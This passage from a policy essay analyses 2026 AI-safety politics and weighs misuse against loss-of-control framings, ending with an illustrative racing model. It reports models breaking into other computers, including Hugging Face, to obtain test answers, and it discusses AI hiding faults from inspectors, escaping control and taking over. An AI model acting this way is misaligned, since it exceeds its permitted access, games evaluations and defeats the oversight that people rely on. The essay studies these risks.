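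The usual answer to Downing is that a company which stops alone gives way to less careful rivals. That is a fair reason not to halt alone, but it doesn't excuse a company that calls for a slowdown and then speeds up. Kokotajlo also criticised the companies' leaders, telling the Senate that Amodei, Altman and Musk had not "meaningfully paced the frontier yet". He suggested distinguishing sincere support from an attempt to win favourable rules by checking whether progress towards automated research slowed at Anthropic and OpenAI.

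Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public is some evidence against the suspicion that the warnings were advertising. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the document set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove sincerity, but a prospectus is an odd place to exaggerate a danger for publicity.

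Like some Republicans, one senior Democrat on a House committee doubted the warnings, telling Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Some opponents of quick legislation still accepted the idea behind it. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress had the expertise to direct a new technology but said that AI "needs a kill switch".

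### The Accord, Amodei's plan and Burnham's compact

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of controls:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
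- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to oversee the whole arrangement

The Accord is mixed under the sorting rule. Biological and chemical threats mainly involve misuse, while the clause on unintended hacking covers what the models had done that summer. The remedies act on the models and the companies that make them rather than on foreign rivals or criminals. The Accord is therefore closer to the system-centric framing than anything else Trump had signed on AI in his second term, apart from the research recommendations in his Action Plan.

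Trump explained it differently. He told reporters that he believed people would use frontier models for good, and added, "And when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this. They can arrest or pursue a person who misuses a model, but they have no obvious way to deal with a model that misbehaves when nobody is misusing it.

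The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

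In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

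These remedies apply to a model because of what it can do, whoever owns it, so the plan is mainly system-centric. It is also structural, because it would bind all the leading competitors at once. Amodei's 2023 testimony put misuse first and began its list of remedies with a secure chip supply. In 2026 he asked for limits on how his own company could use its best model.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. He saw the danger in a few companies using the state against their competitors rather than in the machine. His objection has some force against the testing and the evaluators, which a small developer would find harder to afford. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would most disadvantage whichever company had just moved ahead and would give the others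 time to catch up.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made the most plainly system-centric proposal of the three on 30 November. In a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Only beneficial use is mainly about what people do with AI.

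But a dictator whose AI obeyed every order would satisfy Burnham's principle that humans must stay in control. Only the compact's vague promise of beneficial use could exclude him.

### What had become law by December

Congress appears to have passed none of the federal proposals. The House had only four legislative days left in September before members went home to campaign, and the Senate group working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers had not published a text by mid-month. After the Accord, Johnson told reporters that agreement was "elusive" and that technological change had made the House task force's earlier recommendations obsolete. In November the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still calling for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The state laws on frontier models in California,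 New York and Illinois all predate the September alarm.

Duball reports that campaigners are suing OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack under a state computer fraud law. They argue that the company can't escape liability by saying that its models acted autonomously. If the campaigners win, existing law will give developers a financial reason to keep control of their models.

The Accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. In Britain, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in December.

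Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and AI is likely to be near the top of their agenda in January. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, says candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and the safety of children who use chatbots. The firm expects the new Congress to scrutinise chip exports, AI in war planning, cyberattacks, Chinese models, and how companies test and monitor their own models. Loss of control had become a leading subject among politicians and executives, but it was not one of the main AI issues in the election.

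Proposals from outside Congress increasingly address misuse and loss of control together. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends official hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, that would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, refers to "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and asks for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models. In one chapter, the company proposes both identity checks on customers to prevent misuse and layered safeguards to keep humans in control.

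### Incidents, insiders or companies?

Company support probably kept loss of control in the news and made it harder to dismiss as a fringe concern. It also gave sceptical Republicans a reason to distrust that concern. But it can't have started the revival, because Solender had described a Congress "gripped by AI panic" the day before Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September.

The timing fits the insiders much better. AFP and Solender both trace the alarm to Coxon. Dozens of members of Congress responded to his post even though they were still in recess, so the summer break alone does not explain why the July disclosures had less effect. But insiders had issued similar warnings before, without comparable effect. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, had warned the Senate in 2024, and the July letter came from company employees. Coxon's warning was more personal and had cost him his equity,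 and his former colleagues backed him in public. It also followed two months in which several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other people's computers.

The incidents most clearly influenced what people proposed. Lawler and Gottheimer's bill was about rogue agents, the Accord has a clause on unintended hacking, and Obernolte talked about warning shots. Coxon's prediction of extinction would not by itself have suggested any of these. The best explanation is therefore that the incidents made the danger believable and Coxon turned it into a political event. The two can't be separated completely, because Anthropic disclosed its fourth case the day after he resigned. The election also gave Democrats a reason to accuse Trump of ignoring a danger, whatever they thought of its size.

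If incidents mattered most, the system-centric framing carried little weight in earlier years largely because it lacked real cases, and giving it little weight would have been fairly reasonable. In February, Bengio and colleagues had found no immediate risk of loss of control from current systems. Within six months, a sceptical legislator could read about actual break-ins. This explanation also suggests that attention may fade if the incidents stop, even if the underlying problem remains.

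If insiders mattered most, the earlier problem was that the people who knew most had spoken too cautiously or too privately. Akash Wasil's regret about playing down loss of control in his meetings with congressional staff fits this explanation. So does the reaction to Hubinger and Marks, who openly stated beliefs that many legislators had not realised AI developers held. But legislators had heard blunt warnings in 2023, from Bengio and Russell among others, and had mostly responded by asking about other things.

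Industry opposition helped to defeat SB 1047, but it may not fully explain why the framing was weak. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies endorsed a slowdown, and this led to a voluntary agreement rather than a federal law. Their support may have come too close to the election for Congress to use it. It had also not persuaded the president, who opposed new legislation, or the Republican leaders who decided what the House would vote on.

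## Are the two framings really rivals?

In September 2026, Mike Johnson and Ro Khanna both had China in mind, but Johnson worried about losing the AI race, while Khanna worried that people would lose control of AI. A policymaker has to choose between these framings only if one of the dangers isn't real, or if measures against one make the other worse.

### The case for asking who controls AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the case for focusing on who wields AI in *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, published in August 2024. Any technology can do good or harm, he argued, so "what ultimately matters is who controls it", what they want and which rules bind them. His example is the car that an attacker used as a weapon at the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, which no amount of research on car safety would have prevented.

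Acemoglu uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that a superintelligent machine, unlike a car, could act on its own. He imagines that AGI, or any AI that acts by itself, arrives in 2040. In 2039, AI is already extremely capable, but people still direct it. Those people, whom he calls Corporation X, could use it to destroy democracy on purpose. They could also destroy it by accident, for example by enriching themselves until inequality made democracy unworkable. Safeguards inside the AI would not help, because Corporation X could still use its technology however it liked. Competition from a Corporation Y might only make both more ruthless. Acemoglu concludes that even perfect alignment would not make us safe without much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies and hold governments to account.

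This is a good argument that dangerous people come before dangerous machines, but it doesn't show that the people are the greater danger, or that the two periods are separate, since Acemoglu defines the date of arrival as the day AI starts to act by itself. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the periods overlap, because models that usually followed instructions also did things nobody had asked for. But his argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, since Corporation X can do more with more capable AI. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he says people must have their heads in the sand to think AI is still a "stochastic parrot", a machine that only strings plausible words together.

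Acemoglu says little about how people would stay in control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but regard it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In their account, people lose control when a more capable system first acquires power and then uses it against them. Alignment research tries to prevent the second step, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first by never giving a capable system enough power to cause a catastrophe. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as limiting a program to the access its task requires, making its actions reversible and installing automatic shutoffs.

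They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so the main defences have to be email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. The same defences would give some protection against a misaligned AI, so a government could invest in them without first deciding which danger is greater.

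Narayanan and Kapoor do rank the dangers, however. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. One of their reasons is that organisations make a system prove itself in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. But the models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, before anyone had trusted them with important jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary security, which they want to improve. The break-in still weakens their prediction that market forces will provide most of the protection. They also exclude military AI, where a rival's progress gives commanders a reason to hand over power to AI quickly.

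A critic can reject the view that AI is a normal technology and still treat who controls it as the main concern. *AI is not normal technology* argues that because AI is so unlike earlier inventions, it is all the more important for the West to control its direction.

### The case for asking whether anyone can control it

The question of who controls AI matters only if someone can control it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung point out that people could not use AGI to set up a dictatorship unless they could make it follow their plans. The same is true of a democracy that wants AGI for its defence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to international relations. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence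 might come to rule a world that now has no ruler, but if the system escaped, it might rule instead.

The Center for AI Policy's comparison of AI with an aircraft and its pilot supports a similar point about less extreme systems, since a trustworthy pilot is little protection if a wing falls off. Governments can address both problems, as they do in aviation by licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

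The comparison has two weaknesses. A misaligned AI might hide its faults from inspectors, which an aircraft can't do, so certifying AI could be much harder. And an aircraft in good working order is more useful to a hijacker, so making a machine more reliable doesn't always protect the people around it.

The argument that control comes first is strongest for superintelligence. With weaker systems, people don't need complete control to do harm. A fraudster can profit from a tool that fails half the time, and a government can spy on its citizens with software that makes many mistakes. So for AI that obeys people most of the time, it matters both whether people can control it and who does.

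### How much of the work is shared?

In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, drawing on research he had done at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by telling them to go and do something on their own. What follows will look much the same as if the AI had chosen the goal itself. Ngo pointed to several technical problems that have close counterparts on the other side:

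| Work against misalignment | Similar work against misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI does | Monitoring what users ask it to do |
| Detecting an AI that behaves well until it switches to a different plan | Detecting a hidden trigger that someone has planted to make it misbehave |
| Stopping one AI from sending another a message that makes it do harm | Stopping people from "jailbreaking" an AI, or talking it out of its safeguards |

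Ngo suggested that researchers and governments worry instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. He said outsiders usually would not need to know whether the people or the AIs were in charge.

The technical parallels are convincing, and they help explain why so many budgets and tests serve both purposes. The new category is less convincing. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, and the company operating them had not ordered the attack, so it would be a stretch to call them a coalition seeking power. Who is in charge also matters when a government has to respond, because the threat of prison may deter a criminal but not a model, which developers can retrain instead.

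Ngo's more useful distinction may be between small and large actors, because fears of misuse by each call for opposite policies. If terrorists are the main biological threat, there is a good case for keeping powerful models out of public hands. But states will have the models anyway, so if they are the main threat, everyone else may need open models for defence.

### Can alignment make misuse worse?

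Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that reducing the danger of misaligned AI may increase the danger of misuse. An aligned system has to be aligned with somebody, and if it serves one group, that group can use it against everyone else. In principle, developers could avoid this by aligning it with the interests of every being that matters morally.

It matters who can use the techniques. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and they can change its internal representations to make it more honest or helpful. Anyone with enough access can use the same methods to make it less so, and a small amount of extra training can undo a model's good behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by a system's own designers, or by a government that coerces them, the most straightforward case. Acemoglu's Corporation X would be in this position.

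"Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff" concludes that there is a tradeoff between preventing an AI takeover and preventing human misuse, but not a strict dilemma. Partial alignment might be enough to prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, might also reduce misuse. Several government measures should reduce both risks, including outside assessments before release, liability for harm, identity checks on customers and anything that slows a race. The paper acknowledges that its argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques. If the argument is right, progress on alignment makes the question of who controls AI more urgent, and a government that funds alignment research should also plan for who will control the results.

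Narayanan and Kapoor describe a conflict they call inescapable. Defending against a superintelligence would require central control over a few developers, but defending against people who use AI for their own ends requires spreading power, which often means making strong AI widely available. Licensing makes central control easier, while open models help to spread power.

The conflict over open models cuts across the two framings. Someone who fears uncontrollable AI and someone who fears terrorists may both want to restrict open models, while someone who fears tyrants or monopolies may want more of them. The sharpest disagreement is therefore partly among people who all worry about who controls AI.

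Narayanan and Kapoor list several measures that don't require choosing between the framings, because they would help whatever AI turns out to be: protection for democratic institutions, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and compulsory reports of harmful incidents. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that open models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain months at most. They would use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids. They concede that governments have done little of this, because it requires many agencies to act together. Their preferred remedy therefore depends on a kind of competence that they say the American government lacks.

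### Does the division hide the real cause?

Other critics think that sorting harm into accident and misuse is a mistake. The AI researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thought that calling a catastrophe an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted it. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

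Several readers defended the division. One pointed out that people call Three Mile Island an accident and still blame those responsible. The same reader wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to. The reader also said that people new to the subject often assume the danger must be a person who wants the catastrophe, even after 25 explanations. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that many people adopt the wielder-centric framing before anyone lobbies them.

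Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a case that is both. AI might give some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they don't care about. In Grace's example, a man called Bob gets a great business and the AI gets the future. The harm requires both a selfish Bob and a misaligned AI, and Grace considers it a natural result of an ordinary economy.

Structural problems could also remain even if both questions had good answers. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that if AI produced all wealth, people would have no leverage to make anyone treat them well.

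The critics are right that two categories aren't enough, but their examples still involve human motives and faulty machines. Structural pressures help explain why a decent company might release a system it can't control, which is a reason to change the company's incentives as well as the system.

### A simple model of racing

The choice is hardest when going faster reduces one danger and increases the other, as in Mark Beall's two races. People who disagree about it may still share the same values. When Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

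Let *c* be the chance that people lose control of advanced AI, and *r* the chance that the rival wins if they don't. Let *h* be the harm of a rival's victory as a fraction of the harm of lost control, which counts as 1. The expected harm is then:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*rh*

The first term is the harm from lost control. The second is the harm from a rival's victory, which can happen only if people have kept control.

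Suppose that racing cuts the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3. The figures below are purely illustrative.

| Chance of losing control (careful / racing) | Harm of rival's victory (*h*) | Expected harm if careful | Expected harm if racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.145 | 0.201 |
| 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.278 |
| 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.109 | 0.079 |
| 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.167 |

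In the top row, racing does more harm than it prevents. In the bottom row, where the rival is more frightening and control is easier, racing is clearly better. The middle rows change one belief at a time. Increasing only the fear of the rival makes the two policies almost equal, while reducing only the fear of losing control puts racing well ahead. With the higher chances of losing control, racing is the better policy only if a rival's victory would be at least 45% as bad as lost control. With the lower chances, the threshold is 5%.

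So the case for racing depends heavily on how likely people are to lose control of AI, even when its supporters never mention that risk. Those who want to race because of China are in effect assuming that haste adds little to the risk, while those who want to slow down are assuming that a rival's victory would not be too likely or too terrible.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the rival's pace is fixed. If the rival speeds up in response, racing may raise the risk of losing control without improving anyone's chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it allows for losing control to be worse than any gain from winning. If losing control seems bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it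 seems less bad and the states are close in the race, both keep racing, even if they expect ruin. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, but the paper says the room for one currently looks limited.

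The formula also treats *c* and *h* as independent, although both may depend on how powerful the AI is. People who fear a rival's victory often expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a system capable of that would also be harder to control and do more damage if it escaped. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage may be less likely than supporters of a race suppose. They conclude that it is then no longer true that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

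The two framings also leave out war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could cause one before anybody wins, because states can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and each may think it is ahead. A state that expects to fall behind might also strike early or hand nuclear decisions to machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using the formula at all. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the record of past crashes that insurers use to estimate the chance of a car crash, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason not to set policy by the formula, but the formula can still show which beliefs a policy depends on.

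Finally, the formula counts victory by one's own side as harmless, and Roussel and colleagues likewise treat a safe win as a benefit to the winner. Acemoglu argues that it may not be. To include misuse by one's own side, we can add (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)*u*, where *u* is the harm it would do. In the bottom row of the table, racing loses its advantage once *u* reaches about 0.47, nearly as much as the harm of a rival's victory. If the two victories would be equally bad, the only reason to prefer one policy is that it makes loss of control less likely.
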